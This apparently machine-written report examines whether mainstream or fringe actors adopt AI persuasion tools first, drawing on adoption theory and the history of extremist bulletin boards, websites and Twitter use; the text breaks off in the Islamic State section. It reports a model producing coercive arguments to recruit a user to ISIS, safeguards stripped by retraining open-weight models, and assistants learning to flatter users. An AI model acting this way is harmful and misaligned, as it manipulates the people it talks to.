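# Who adopts AI persuasion tools first: mainstream or fringe actors?

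## What counts as an AI persuasion tool, and who counts as fringe?

An AI persuasion tool is an AI system that someone uses deliberately to change what people believe or do. It may make content, hold conversations or run social media accounts. Political parties, governments, companies, health agencies, extremist movements and sellers of false cures have reasons to want such tools. Some of these are mainstream actors, meaning people or organizations that established institutions accept as legitimate. Others are fringe actors, whose aims or factual claims those institutions reject.

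The order of adoption could matter because the first side to use a tool has a head start until its rivals use it too. During that time, it reaches people who hear no equally well-made reply, and it learns from their responses what works. If those people stay persuaded, or come to trust one source and stop listening to others, a later rival will find it harder to win them over. The order could also matter very little, because rivals may copy the tool within weeks or the tool may barely change opinions.

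### Three kinds of tool

The simplest tools generate images, video and text. A campaign worker describes a poster, a model returns it in seconds, and a person decides whether to publish it. The result persuades or fails as any leaflet does, by giving many readers the same message with no chance to reply. AI changes the cost and the number of versions. In *Risks from AI persuasion* (2021), AI safety researcher Beth Barnes already listed marketing copy among the leading uses of language models.

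A conversational persuader is a chatbot that someone has instructed or trained to change the mind of the person it is talking to. It can respond to each objection that person raises. Barnes thought such chatbots had most of the untapped power to persuade, because the main limit on persuasion is personal time. In her view, friends and partners probably shift people's views far more than media do, but no campaign can give every voter that much personal attention. She also sketched how a developer might train such a system by paying people $20 an hour to chat with it for ten minutes, asking them afterwards what they think, and adjusting the model towards whatever moved their answers. At that rate, $100 million would pay for 30 million conversations.

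An AI persuasion tool may not need special training. *Frontier LLMs Attempt to Persuade into Harmful Topics*, from the research organisation FAR.AI, reports that Google's general-purpose model Gemini 2.5 Pro produced empathic and coercive arguments when researchers prompted it to persuade a user to join ISIS. The test measures whether a model will attempt persuasion, not whether the attempt would succeed. The researchers also warn that users can get around safeguards by retraining a model. This is easiest with an open-weight model, which anyone can download, run and retrain without the developer's supervision.

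Automated accounts are the third kind. Software posts, replies and likes other posts under invented names. Much of the effect comes from the apparent size of the crowd, so no single post has to be convincing. Daniel Kokotajlo, a forecaster known for the scenario *AI 2027*, told Collier (2026) in *Before he wrote AI 2027, he predicted the world in 2026* that he often goes to Reddit to find out what ordinary people think. He treats the commenters as representative, although he knows how easily bots could exploit the habit. Automated accounts are useful in an influence operation, an organised attempt to sway opinion that hides who is behind it.

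An actor can combine all three, but each has different requirements. Anyone with a subscription can make a poster. A persuasive chatbot needs people who are willing to talk to it, and a network of false accounts has to avoid detection by the platform. An actor could therefore easily adopt one kind early and another late.

"Persuasion" here covers honest argument as well as trickery. *Lies, Damned Lies, and Distributional Language Statistics (2024)* notes that there may often be no clear line between rational and manipulative persuasion, citing the selective use of facts as an example. AI persuasion tools therefore include both a health agency's chatbot that cites trial data and a chatbot that invents the data.

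*Persuasion Tools* (Kokotajlo, 2020) covers an even wider range of tools, including "feeders", the recommendation algorithms that choose what people see, and "analyzers", which work out which message suits which audience. Feeders fall outside the definition used here because they rank content without making it. Including them would bias the answer towards a few very large companies from the outset, because only a platform's owner can adjust its feed to favour a message. Kokotajlo also lists a "coach", which advises a human persuader on what to say next. In May 2021 he added a real example, a *New York Times* tool for getting people to vaccinate, and called it a worrying precedent. One of the earliest cases in this literature therefore came from an established newspaper, in a cause that medical experts support.

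### Three scales behind one word

"Mainstream or fringe" combines three distinctions: resources (money, staff, data and an existing audience), institutional standing (whether courts, parliaments, public agencies and the established press treat an actor as legitimate), and agreement with expert evidence. A national health agency usually scores high on all three and a lone seller of a fake cancer cure scores low on all of them, so a single label often seems adequate. It is inadequate for actors with mixed scores, such as a rich, respectable company that funds doubt about the harm its product does, or a tiny patients' group that has no money but gets the medicine right.

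Whether Alternative for Germany (AfD) counts as fringe can depend heavily on the scale used. By size it is a major party. It came second in the 2025 federal election, and International IDEA's *Authorities classify the AfD party as 'right-wing extremist'* (2025) notes that the party could lose state funding. By August 2026 some polls put it first in the country, according to DW's *Germany's AfD is labeled far right, populist or extremist* (2026).

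Whether the AfD counts as fringe is much harder to settle. In May 2025 Germany's domestic intelligence agency classified the whole party as "right-wing extremist", but put the label on hold after the party sued. *German intelligence must pause extremist label for AfD* (Shelton and Hallam, 2026) reports that in February 2026 a Cologne court ordered the agency to stop calling the party a confirmed extremist group until the judges could decide whether the label was lawful. But five of the party's sixteen state branches already carried that label at state level, DW reported, and a higher court had upheld the milder federal category of "suspected case" in 2024. The extremism researcher Armin Pfahl-Traughber told DW that the party, founded in 2013, began as a democratic right-wing party with an extremist minority and has since become an extremist party with a democratic minority.

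In December 2026, the parliament of Saxony-Anhalt elected the AfD's Ulrich Siegmund as state premier. He is the first politician from a far-right party to hold such a post in Germany since the Second World War, according to Xinhua's *AfD wins first German state premiership in Saxony-Anhalt* (2026). The AfD had won 43.8% of the vote in September and holds 39 of the 83 seats. Siegmund received 44 votes in a secret ballot, so at least five members of other parties must have backed him.

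None of this shows where the AfD stands on the third scale. The intelligence agency's case concerns the constitution, in particular the party's efforts to give Germans with a migration background an inferior legal status. The agency did not rule on whether the party's factual claims are true, which would require checking each one.

Suppose researchers find that the AfD uses AI images earlier or more heavily than its rivals. Judged by resources, this is a large party exploiting its size, but judged by standing, it is an extremist party getting ahead of the democratic ones, at least for anyone who accepts the agency's view. For the years before December 2026, the AfD is also a challenger, meaning a candidate or party that is out of office. Most challengers are not fringe, and many of the reasons they might have for trying something new would apply equally to a moderate opposition party.

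This report's definition of "fringe" follows the second scale, counts rejected factual claims as one ground for rejection, and leaves out wealth and size. The AfD is therefore a disputed case, and a finding about it is more useful when reported with the scale and the date. The date matters because an actor's standing and resources can change. If a government puts a critic of vaccines in charge of a health ministry, the critic's standing and resources jump, while his or her agreement with the evidence stays the same. Within a month, the fringe campaigner's messages can become the state's, backed by a public budget.

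The same actor, whether fringe or mainstream, can both attack and defend. Attacking means spreading falsehood or persuading covertly, and defending means correcting, filtering, detecting or resisting such efforts. Barnes expected China and, to some extent, Russia to use AI in their online propaganda, but she added that many other countries, including the United States and the United Kingdom, also run disinformation operations under false identities. A fringe group that exposes one of those operations is defending.

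Defensive tools can also become persuasion tools. Barnes sketched a pessimistic future in which Western technology companies, under pressure to stop "fake news", build systems that reply to misleading posts. The companies then tune the replies for how well they change minds, taking the target beliefs from experts and authorities. The result is very close to a tool for persuading people of whatever the authorities currently believe, which is fine only when those beliefs are correct.

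### The optimistic assumption

The hopeful view of AI persuasion is that the responsible side will get there first and that this will protect everyone else. For that to work, four things have to be true:

1. Actors with more resources, or with scientific evidence on their side, adopt the tools before their opponents do.
2. Their first use (the earliest known deployment) grows into use at scale, meaning routine deployment that reaches many people.
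3. Use at scale changes beliefs in the direction the users want.
4. The change survives after opponents get the same tools.

Kokotajlo and Barnes come closest to discussing this chain, and neither states it whole. It is assembled from parts of their arguments and others'.

Each link can fail while the others hold, so each needs its own test, in that order. The first is awkward because its "or" joins two groups that only partly overlap, the rich and the scientifically correct. It also depends on an old dispute between the normalisation hypothesis, that actors who dominate offline come to dominate a new medium too, and the equalisation hypothesis, that cheap media narrow the gap between small and large political actors. The third link depends on the persuasive effect, the average shift in a belief or attitude that a message or conversation causes, measured in points on a scale from 0 to 100.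 A shift of a point or two may be worthless to a campaign that reaches a thousand people but decisive for one that reaches millions in a close election.

A chain like this can be unlikely to hold even when each link is likely. If each of the four links had a 70% chance of holding given the ones before it, the whole chain would hold about 24% of the time (0.7 to the fourth power). The 70% figure is only an illustration, and the responsible side could still do well in another way, such as by arriving late with better arguments.

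Kokotajlo argued that unequal access to persuasion tools matters. He pictured ideologies competing for adherents, and expected some to use the tools both to win converts and to make their existing members harder for rivals to convert. He thought the balance between ideologies might stay the same if all of them had equally good tools, but he considered that unrealistic because larger ideologies would have more money and data to build better ones, and the tools would improve with use. He therefore expected a world with fewer and more powerful ideologies. A reader's reply to Barnes's report made a similar point, that ideologies with the latest technology win people over from ideologies without it, and also win people who had no strong ideology before.

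This supports the parts of the optimistic chain in which size brings better tools and better tools bring adherents. But the mechanism doesn't depend on truth, so it would work just as well for a large movement that is wrong. Kokotajlo thought it possible but not probable that well-equipped debate would favour the truth. He also expected gradual progress and improving defences to keep the overall shift modest. When another reader suggested that the tools might make every ideology better at keeping its adherents without changing the number of ideologies, he conceded that he had perhaps been wrong to stress the number. This matters for the fourth link because, if early adopters use the tools mainly to keep their own members, a latecomer may be unable to win those people back even with an equally good tool.

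Barnes made a different argument about the order of adoption. She wrote that truth-tracking assistants and filters can protect people from manipulation if people adopt them before powerful persuasion arrives. After some point of no return, she argued, whoever controls the persuasive systems could co-opt any attempt to guarantee truthful AI. On this account, the public has to adopt protective tools first. A health agency would not meet that condition by buying a persuasive chatbot a year before the anti-vaccine movement did.

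Nor did she predict that the protective tools would win the race. Their wide adoption belongs to her optimistic scenario, where after ten years most people prefer assistants with a certificate of truthfulness. In her central scenario developers train assistants largely on user feedback, and the assistants learn to tell people what they want to hear. A few people with technical ability or money tune models to found small cults. They include technologists with strange beliefs about AI, television preachers and peddlers of pseudoscientific cures, and about 1% of the population has given money to one of these groups or regularly chats with its AI. Governments ban the practice and shut down anything too big, while small new ones keep appearing. States, for their part, filter information and nudge opinion gently on secondary issues. So both mainstream and fringe actors use the tools in her middle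 case, on different scales. (She thought it fairly unlikely that the strongest form of persuasion would become feasible well before AI capable of long-term strategy, at 15%, and called her probabilities "very made-up".)

Two of her side remarks count against the first link. The first was that money may not turn into competence. The AI company DeepMind built the protein-structure system AlphaFold, even though the pharmaceutical industry is enormous and had strong reasons to want one. She also argued that people with left-leaning and cosmopolitan views fill most jobs in academia, journalism and the creative professions in the United States, so populist causes are short of skilled writers. AI could do that work, so populist causes would gain more from the same tool than their opponents would, and would have more reason to adopt it early.

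In 2021 Kokotajlo wrote a scenario in which AI propaganda grew enormously between 2024 and 2026, and he told Collier in 2026 that he had "basically missed" on this. He had usually explained this by saying that governments, corporations and political parties were slower to push the technology than he had feared. If so, the best-resourced actors were the slow ones, which is the opposite of what the first link requires. But he was no longer sure that the explanation was true, or even that there was little propaganda, because the people who run bot farms have the data and do not publish it.

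## Why would outsiders adopt a new tool before established actors?

Kokotajlo attributes the shortage of AI propaganda to governments, corporations and parties moving slowly. This leaves open why they would, given that they usually have more money, data and staff than their opponents. Some theories of adoption predict that outsiders try a new tool first because they gain more from it and risk less. Others predict that the best-resourced actors lead, at least once it becomes expensive to use the tool well. Nearly all the research behind these theories is about earlier innovations, such as a drug, aircraft carriers and Twitter, so applying it to AI persuasion takes some inference.

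### What outsiders gain

A group that newspapers and broadcasters ignore has few ways to reach the public, so a new channel is more useful to it than to a party whose leader appears on the evening news. This argument applies only partly to AI, because an image generator can make a poster but can't distribute it, and the group still needs followers or an advertising budget. A network of false accounts or a popular chatbot can provide an audience as well. Exclusion from the news should therefore attract outsiders to false accounts and chatbots more than to image generators.

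Exclusion may also matter less than it used to. Albert and La Raja argue that American parties have lost much of their control over candidate nomination, campaign finance and political communication. An American insurgent who already reaches millions of people on social media does not need AI to get past a gatekeeper.

Outsiders may gain more from a new tool even when they have good access to the media, because established actors already have methods that work. A governing party with a competent advertising agency gains only as much as the AI's posters improve on the agency's, while a party with no designer gains the whole value of having posters. Barnes's remark that populist causes are short of skilled writers is another example.

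In *The MoveOn Effect*, the political scientist David Karpf (2012) argued that the side out of power in American party politics has more reason to take up new political technology. He used these "outparty innovation incentives" to explain why the internet-based advocacy groups of the 2000s, such as MoveOn and the blog Daily Kos, grew up mainly on the left, while conservatives repeatedly tried and failed to build equivalents. A party that has just lost has more reason than the winner to doubt its old methods.

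The timing fits the theory that parties innovate when they are out of power. According to Karpf's *Rethinking Political Innovation*, campaigners founded the New Organizing Institute, the main training centre for progressive digital staff, after the Democrats' defeat in 2004. The conservative Tea Party movement was disrupting congressional town halls by 2009, the year after the Republicans lost the White House. But power changed hands only a few times in this period, so the theory rests on very few observations. The left could have led for an unrelated reason, such as having more supporters who worked in technology.

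Outsiders may also be able to decide faster. An established party may need its lawyers, press office and leader to agree before it publishes anything unusual, whereas a small group may consist of one person. An adaptation of the book by Karpf (2014) gives an example from Wisconsin in February 2011, when the Republican governor moved to curtail the bargaining rights of public employees' unions. Within 48 hours, newer online groups with no real staff presence in the state capital had redirected key staff and begun raising money. Older groups such as the Sierra Club probably sympathised but stayed out because their members pay them to work on one issue. Their funding and staff structure kept them from moving, rather than conservatism or hostility to technology.

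Karpf now thinks he overrated innovation. He teaches campaigners that a legislator who usually gets 20 calls on an issue will notice 100. Other groups then copy the tactic, 100 calls becomes normal, and everyone works harder for the same attention. An organisation that officials have known for years may get a meeting without any new tactic. He also thinks the New Organizing Institute collapsed in 2015 partly because donors lost interest once it no longer looked new. If AI persuasion follows the same pattern, outsiders could be the first to use a tool and still lack the money to use it at scale.

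### When disapproval keeps central people away

Researchers who study how new practices spread have considered reputation for decades. Everett Rogers's *Diffusion of Innovations*, the standard textbook, describes a two-year campaign to persuade families in the Peruvian village of Los Molinas to boil their drinking water. Only eleven of about two hundred families adopted the practice. Local tradition linked heat with illness, and village norms reserved boiled water for the sick. One woman who did boil her water had come from the highlands, and she had little to lose from the villagers' disapproval because they would never fully accept her anyway.

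Other studies found that well-connected people adopt first. Granovetter (1973), in *The Strength of Weak Ties*, contrasts the view that early innovators are social deviants with research on doctors, which found that those whom colleagues named most often adopted a new drug substantially earlier. In 1970, the sociologist Marshall Becker offered a way to reconcile the two findings, using public health programmes. Central figures led in adopting programmes that seemed safe and uncontroversial, but marginal figures led when a programme seemed risky, because central figures had a professional reputation to protect. Herbert Menzel, who had worked on the study of doctors, similarly argued that well-integrated people lead when an innovation fits the group's norms and marginal people lead when it breaks them.

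I would be a mistake to lean on the drug study too heavily.

 

Burt (1987) reanalysed the same data in *Social Contagion and Innovation* and found no evidence that a doctor's network position affected adoption once he accounted for doctors copying colleagues in similar positions. Becker's evidence from public health programmes is separate, so this objection doesn't apply to it.

A party or agency also differs from a doctor because it is made up of many people. *Advances in the Study of Diffusion of Innovation in Health Care Organizations* warns that people inside a hospital or health department have different interests, so researchers cannot treat its decision as one person's. *Notes on the Unit of Adoption in Diffusion Research* gives the example of a chief or group of elders whose decision binds a whole tribe. Both situations can arise with AI. A campaign intern can post an AI image without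 asking anyone, which would count as the party's first use. A chatbot that speaks for the party to every voter probably needs the leadership's consent.

If Becker is right, the order of adoption depends on what the tool is used for. Few people would object if a campaign used AI to draft a fundraising email, but many would object if it faked an opponent's voice. Established actors could therefore adopt AI before outsiders for emails but after them for fakes, even in the same election. The order also depends on whose disapproval an actor cares about. The leader of an extremist movement is marginal in the country but central in the movement. If the members enjoy fakes that mock the press, using them may raise the leader's standing with the only people whose opinion he or she values.

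### Money and the ability to reorganise

The simplest argument that established actors would adopt first is that they can buy whatever a new tool requires, including the skills they lack. In *Prototype Politics*, Kreiss (2016) found that American campaigns sometimes hired people without political experience to bring in knowledge from technology companies and other businesses. A large party that falls behind on AI could do the same.

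But money doesn't help much if the organisation cannot change its habits. In *Nonstate Actors and the Diffusion of Innovations*, the political scientist Michael Horowitz uses his adoption-capacity theory to assess an innovation by how much money adoption takes and how much the adopter must change its training, recruitment and ways of working. He calls the ability to make such changes "organisational capital". He expects older organisations to have less of it, because they have more layers of approval and more senior people whose status depends on the old methods.

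Horowitz's *The Diffusion of Military Power* (2010) compares innovations that differ in how much they cost and how much reorganisation they require. Nuclear weapons were expensive but required little reorganisation, so they widened the gap between major powers and other states. Carrier warfare was both expensive and organisationally difficult, and most navies gave up on it or bought submarines and missiles to counter it. Suicide bombing was cheap but organisationally difficult. Horowitz cites an estimate of $150 for a bomb, but a group had to recruit people willing to kill themselves and accept losing them. Long-established groups such as the Provisional IRA and the Basque group ETA never adopted it, while Hezbollah began using it the year it was founded.

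Gilli and Gilli, in *The spread of military innovations*, dispute that last case. They think groups used suicide bombing when they faced technologically superior enemies, regardless of how the groups were organised. In *Authors’ Response to Michael C. Horowitz* (2015), they point out that 18 of the 41 adopters in Horowitz's data formed after the attacks of 11 September 2001. Such groups may have formed because they already wanted to use the method, in which case their youth doesn't show that they were flexible. When Gilli and Gilli added a measure of how mechanised each group's enemy was, the theory's key variable lost statistical significance in seven of nine models. They accept that organisational obstacles slow the spread of other innovations, such as drones.

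Their main objection, that a non-adopter may be unable to use a tool or may not want it, also applies to AI persuasion. If a governing party publishes no AI images, the reason could be slow approval, fear of scandal or a judgement that AI images don't win votes. Counting images cannot show which explanation is right. Similarly, if founders started a movement in 2025 in order to use AI, its early use of AI would not show that young movements are flexible.

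*Artificial Intelligence, International Competition, and the Balance of Power* (2018) applies Horowitz's theory to military AI and gives reasons to expect any head start to be short. Training a model can take a lot of computing power, but running it takes far less, and software spreads more easily than ships. Technology that companies develop for profit also tends to spread faster than technology with only military uses. But if only the richest countries and companies can afford the computing power, the strongest systems would increase their advantage. In *AI and the Diffusion of Global Power*, Horowitz expects AI's general-purpose character to limit first-mover advantages in most applications.

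For persuasion, the theory predicts different early adopters for different tools. An image generator subscription is cheap and fits into the work of an existing media team, so almost anyone can adopt it and nobody should lead for long. A chatbot that improvises answers to voters is harder to adopt for a party whose press office clears every statement, which favours young groups with few rules. An AI persuader trained on millions of paid conversations, like the one Barnes sketched, favours well-funded groups.

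Established organisations resist some kinds of AI more than others. Horowitz's *Artificial Intelligence, International Competition, and the Balance of Power* contrasts Project Maven, a Pentagon programme for analysing drone video, with the X-47B, a drone that could take off from and land on aircraft carriers autonomously. Project Maven was easier to introduce because it threatened no high-status job. The military declined to fund the X-47B, which Horowitz attributes to bureaucratic resistance. Similarly, a political party would probably resist a chatbot that replaces its press team more than software that drafts leaflets for the team.

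### Motivation first, resources later

The motivation-resource diffusion model offers an explanation for why small parties might lead at first and large ones later. Two political scientists developed it to account for Dutch parties' use of Facebook and Twitter, and began by interviewing 11 party officials. The officials wanted to reach voters and journalists, which the model classes as extrinsic motivation. Some also thought that social media suited the kind of party they belonged to, which is intrinsic motivation. One described using it as a "celebration of being modern". But party leaders could have a motive to hold back, because ordinary members of parliament might use their accounts to build a personal following or criticise the leadership.

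Resources in this model include money, which buys better software and graphics, and skilled volunteers, who can partly substitute for money. In the early phase, few voters are on the new platform and basic use is cheap, so how a party sees itself matters most. Later, most voters are on the platform and using it well costs more. Parties with money or skilled help then catch up, unless their leaders are too afraid of losing control.

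The researchers tested the model on the ten parties that won seats in the 2010 Dutch election and the eleven that won seats in 2012. They treated 2010 as the early phase and 2012 as the later one because the share of candidates on Twitter rose from 34% to 76%. They scored each party on its presence on the platforms and on whether it used them to inform, engage, mobilise and interact with people. They then used crisp-set qualitative comparative analysis, coding each characteristic as yes or no and looking for combinations that go with an outcome. This method suits a small number of cases but does not estimate effect sizes.

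Three parties used social media professionally in 2010: the Greens, the progressive liberals of D66 and the Party for the Animals. The researchers class all three as postmaterialist, meaning they prioritize values such as self-expression and quality of life. By 2012 the three large traditional parties had caught up. So had the ChristianUnion, a small party that got help from a sympathetic broadcaster with a seven-person online team. The two populist parties, the Socialist Party and Geert Wilders's Party for Freedom, did not reach the professional standard in either year, although populist leaders used social media heavily.

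This partly supports the theory that being out of power matters. Three of the seven parties in opposition in 2010 were early users, while none of the three governing parties was. But the other four opposition parties weren't early users, so being in opposition was not enough on its own. The data cannot fully separate the effect of ideology from that of opposition, because the three postmaterialist parties were also small and out of government in both years. The researchers favoured ideology as the explanation because party officials linked their use of social media to their party's identity, not to being in opposition.

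The result for populists may not carry over to AI images. A party's head office can make an image without giving any member of parliament a platform, so a controlling leader has little to fear from it. The researchers made a similar point about micro-targeting, which tailors advertisements to narrow groups of voters. They also expected large parties to catch up faster with micro-targeting because the voters were already on the platforms. Both points apply to AI images posted on existing accounts. A chatbot is riskier for such a leader because it might contradict them in thousands of private conversations.

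Large parties may also adopt a tool simply because their rivals have. *When do parties go digital?* (2025) distinguishes between digital tools for member participation and those for communicating with the public. Right-wing parties were less likely to offer members digital participation, but ideology had no effect on public communication, which only competition between parties explained. If AI tools spread in the same way, one party's success would quickly lead others to adopt them, and a small head start would matter little.

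### A worked example

A simple rule shows how several of these mechanisms interact. Suppose an actor adopts a tool when

expected gain > money cost + (chance of scandal × damage from scandal).

In this invented example, a small radical party expects to gain €40,000 from a tool and would lose €10,000 in a scandal. A governing party expects to gain €200,000, because it has a larger audience, but would lose €600,000. The tool costs €50,000, and the chance of a scandal is 50% at first.

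| Situation | Small radical party | Governing party |
|---|---|---|
| At first | 40 against 55: no | 200 against 350: no |
| Price falls to 10 | 40 against 15: adopts | 200 against 310: no |
| Chance of scandal falls to 5%, price stays at 50 | 40 against 50.5: no | 200 against 80: adopts |
| Both fall | 40 against 10.5: adopts | 200 against 40: adopts |

A radical party adopts the tool when its price falls, while a governing party adopts it when using it becomes less stigmatized. The order of adoption therefore depends on whether price or stigma falls first, even if neither party changes its aims or gets better at using technology.

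Changing the assumptions can reverse these results. If the governing party's advertising agency is already so good that the tool adds only 30, the party doesn't adopt it even after both falls, because its total cost is still 40. If outrage brings the radical party free publicity worth 30 instead of damage worth 10, a 50% chance of outrage is worth 15. The party then adopts at the original price, since its gain of 40 exceeds its total cost of 35. If a more powerful tool costs 150 while the chance of scandal is 5%, only the governing party buys it, with a gain of 200 against a total cost of 180.

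The rule does not account for time. Approval steps can delay an established actor's adoption for months after it becomes worthwhile, and a rival's success can suddenly raise the expected gain.

### Predictions that separate the theories

A small, young, radical party in opposition fits almost every theory of outsider adoption, so finding one among the first users of AI would settle little. The theories disagree about other cases:

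- If exclusion from the media matters most, actors with little coverage should lead whatever their views, and more clearly in false accounts and chatbots than in images. A radical party that is on television every night should be no quicker than a moderate one.
- If being out of power matters most, moderate opposition parties should be about as quick as radical ones, and a party should lose its lead after it wins. The AfD offers a test, because it won the premiership of Saxony-Anhalt in December 2026, as Xinhua reported, while remaining in opposition nationally.
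- If reputation matters most, outsiders should lead only in uses that many people disapprove of, and established actors should catch up when disapproval fades, even if the price stays the same. Established actors may also use AI where nobody can see it, so a count of public posts would exaggerate the outsiders' lead.
- If adoption capacity matters most, a new centrist party should beat an old extremist one to tools that require reorganisation. Rich actors should lead in expensive tools, and cheap, easy ones should spread too quickly for anyone to lead for long.
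- If the motivation-resource model is right, parties that think of themselves as modern should start first, including green and liberal ones. Large parties should overtake most small ones as good use becomes more expensive, so the first users and the heaviest users would often be different parties.
- If competition matters most, adoption should follow a rival's visible success, and neither size nor ideology should predict much once researchers take that into account.

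## How early did extremist movements go online?

In the early 1980s the American white-supremacist movement was short of money, had no friendly broadcaster and had little reputation to lose. Nearly every theory of outsider adoption predicts that such a movement would go online early, and many accounts say it did. Conway, Scrivens and Macnair, in *Right-Wing Extremists’ Persistent Online Presence*, describe the extreme right as quick to adopt a variety of online tools. But Winter (2019), in *Online Hate*, argues that, apart from one website, the American far right did not take up the internet quickly, effectively or widely.

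Both views are based on largely the same few pioneers. Recruiting members, coordinating existing ones, getting round censorship and persuading outsiders are different goals, so how much the pioneers achieved depends on which they were pursuing.

### Bulletin boards in 1984 and 1985

In the spring of 1984, Louis Beam, a former Ku Klux Klan leader from Texas, announced the Aryan Nations Liberty Net in a printed newsletter. It was a bulletin board system, a program running on a single personal computer with a telephone line, and callers dialled in by modem to read articles or leave messages. Beam wanted the white supremacist movement to work through small separate cells, so that an informer in one could not expose the rest, and the cells needed a way to communicate. According to *Online Extremism Is Decades in the Making* (Hoffman and Ware, 2024), he presented his plan for the network at the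 1983 congress of the neo-Nazi group Aryan Nations and spent a year getting it to work.

Hoffman and Ware write that Liberty Net was meant to attract young computer hackers, link like-minded groups, raise money, and spread propaganda without government interference. Beam offered Klan and Aryan Nations officers a special access code. Stern adds in *Hate and the Internet* that Beam used the technology to issue a hit list. A 1980s report in The Atlanta Journal-Constitution mentions such a list, which reportedly included the civil rights lawyer Morris Dees and went out through one of at least five nationwide computer networks.

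Beam may not have been first even among white supremacists. Kahn, in *Far-right extremists have been organizing online since before the internet*, names him as the first, but Laura Smith, in a history of the movement in the New Zealand Herald, writes that George Dietz, publisher of the magazine *Liberty Bell*, opened a board shortly before him. Dietz's board ran on an Apple IIe and at first carried articles from the magazine. Bruns (2024), in *The 1980s Prehistory of White Supremacist Websites*, summarises a talk by the researcher Ian Glazman-Schillinger, who said that the board soon introduced pseudonyms because callers asked for them.

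A third board followed in 1985. Tom Metzger, the leader of White Aryan Resistance, ran it on a Commodore 64 with a modem that carried 300 bits a second. At that speed, about 30 characters a second, a 2,000-word article would have taken nearly seven minutes to arrive, often at long-distance rates.

The boards' most obvious use was getting around censorship. Dietz had been mailing neo-Nazi publications to Europe, where much of the material was illegal and officials could seize it in a way they could not seize a phone call. In August 1984 a flyer in Canada advertised remote access to texts that Canadian law banned.

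Some material also reached outsiders. Kahn describes computer games, such as one in which the player runs a concentration camp, that neo-Nazis shared through bulletin boards and copied onto disks for schoolchildren. In a poll from the early 1990s, 39% of Austrian high school students knew of such games and 22% had seen them, which are high figures for fringe propaganda. However, the disks may have reached more students than the bulletin boards did, and students who saw a game did not necessarily agree with it.

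Evidence of recruitment is thin. In *The Web of Hate*, a report for the Anti-Defamation League, a Jewish civil rights organisation, Hoffman (1996) says the 1980s effort floundered. Equipment was expensive, software was primitive, and few members had the skills to run a board. A local board generally drew a handful of calls a day. Winter notes that Aryan Nations itself still spread its message mainly through a magazine, newsletters and its annual congress.

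### Newsgroups and Stormfront

By the early 1990s a few hundred bulletin boards served the far right, according to Stern, and extremists had also begun using Usenet, a large collection of public discussion groups. He thinks this instant communication helped the anti-government militia movement grow from one organisation in Montana in February 1994 to groups in more than 36 states by April 1995.

Coordinating in public exposed the movements to monitoring. A few dozen researchers and activists were reading the same discussions, and in early April 1995 Stern's employer, the American Jewish Committee, used what they had learned to warn of possible attacks on the government. An accompanying memo pointed to 19 April. On that day Timothy McVeigh bombed a federal building in Oklahoma City and killed 168 people.

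Don Black, another former Klan leader, had learned to use computers in prison while serving a sentence for plotting to overthrow the government of Dominica. He ran a bulletin board in the early 1990s and turned it into a website, Stormfront, in March 1995 (Hoffman's report says May). The site cost him about $200 a month. Gizmodo reports that Stormfront, often called the first hate site, was the first white nationalist site to gain traction, but that others had tried to build such sites before it.

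Stormfront let its members post opinions and reply to each other, while most far-right sites of the time only gave visitors something to read. *Stormfront*, a profile by the Southern Poverty Law Center, a civil rights organisation that tracks hate groups, attributes much of the site's success to this interaction. Members also exchanged birthday greetings, and the site ran essay contests.

Being early helped Black partly because it got him coverage in traditional media, including the broadcast media that his movement complained of being shut out of. Newspapers around the world wrote about his site because it was new, and each major television appearance brought a spike in visitors.

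David Goldman monitored these sites for six years through his own site, HateWatch. In the Southern Poverty Law Center's *Harvard Law School Librarian Discusses Cyberhate*, he said that websites had not been very good at recruiting newcomers and mostly excited people who were already committed. He thought email lists and chat rooms worked better because people could talk to each other. He also thought the sites had turned some ordinary parents into a new kind of activist, because they did not like finding the sites on the family computer.

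In the Southern Poverty Law Center's *Media Attention to Extremist Groups Online Gleans Supporters*, Chip Berlet, a researcher on the far right, said that the internet had not brought established groups many card-carrying members. But he believed it had helped more alienated young white men focus their anger on Jews or black people. If he is right, the sites persuaded some outsiders who never joined a group and so would not appear on a membership list. Berlet and Goldman were both giving informed impressions, and Goldman conceded that the effect on recruitment was hard to quantify.

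### British fascists and American servers

British fascists arrived on the web a few years later. *Pioneers of World Wide Web Fascism*, Jackson's study of archived copies of their sites, describes these fascists as eager early adopters, though often amateurish and poorly resourced. Nick Griffin wrote in 1999, shortly before he became leader of the British National Party (BNP), that the internet could destroy the mass media's position as gatekeepers. By March 2001 the party's site offered about 125 essays, reviews and interviews, as well as video files and a page that took donations by credit card. To join, people still had to print a form and post it.

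The rival National Front had a much smaller site. In November 1999 it consisted of a homepage and seven other pages, and its contact page listed one email address and nineteen postal addresses. Jackson attributes the gap between the two parties to resources, so money mattered even among outsiders equally keen to go online.

The sites also had different aims. The BNP wanted to persuade outsiders by looking respectable to voters. Redwatch, which neo-Nazis launched in 2001, published photographs and addresses of left-wing activists to intimidate them. Blood & Honour, a neo-Nazi music network, sold CDs.

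Jackson does not compare any of these sites with those of the main British parties, but he reports the writer Jamie Bartlett's view that the BNP's site was relatively sophisticated for a party site of the 2000s. The launch dates are also uncertain, because the archive's first copy of the BNP's site, from August 2000, shows only that the site existed by then. The BNP peaked electorally in 2009, when it won two seats in the European Parliament, and lost both in 2014.

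The internet attracted German extremists partly for legal reasons. Capitanchik and Whine point out in a policy paper on antisemitism and racism online that incitement to racial hatred is a crime in most European countries, while the American constitution protects much of the same speech. Kahn reports that by 2000 the German government had found and banned more than 300 German right-wing websites, ten times as many as four years earlier. American white supremacists responded by offering foreign allies anonymous space on servers in the United States.

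This makes national counts hard to interpret. Winter cites a 2003 Council of Europe figure that 2,500 of 4,000 hate sites were based in the United States, but some may have been based there because of American law, whatever their writers' nationality.

Hosting a site abroad to evade a country's laws did not guarantee readers in that country. Ernst Zündel, a German Holocaust denier living in Toronto, kept his site in California and published in German, English and French. By his own count, 82% of his visitors came from the United States and 3% from Germany. Hosting abroad did not always protect the author from prosecution either. British prosecutors secured the conviction of Simon Sheppard, who ran a conspiracy site and helped to create Redwatch, for inciting racial hatred through a website hosted abroad. Jackson calls the case a legal first.

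### Islamic State on Twitter

Islamic State came late to Twitter, its best-known medium. The platform was eight years old when the group captured the Iraqi city of Mosul in June 2014, and politicians, broadcasters and celebrities had been using it for years. The group's supporters stood out for how intensively they used it. Some installed an app called The Dawn of Glad Tidings, which posted the group's messages from their personal accounts and spaced them out to avoid Twitter's spam filter.

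J. M. Berger and Jonathon Morgan estimated in *The ISIS Twitter Census* (2015) that ISIS supporters used at least 46,000 Twitter accounts in the last four months of 2014. Much of ISIS's success on Twitter came from between 500 and 2,000 very active accounts, so a fairly small group could look much larger.

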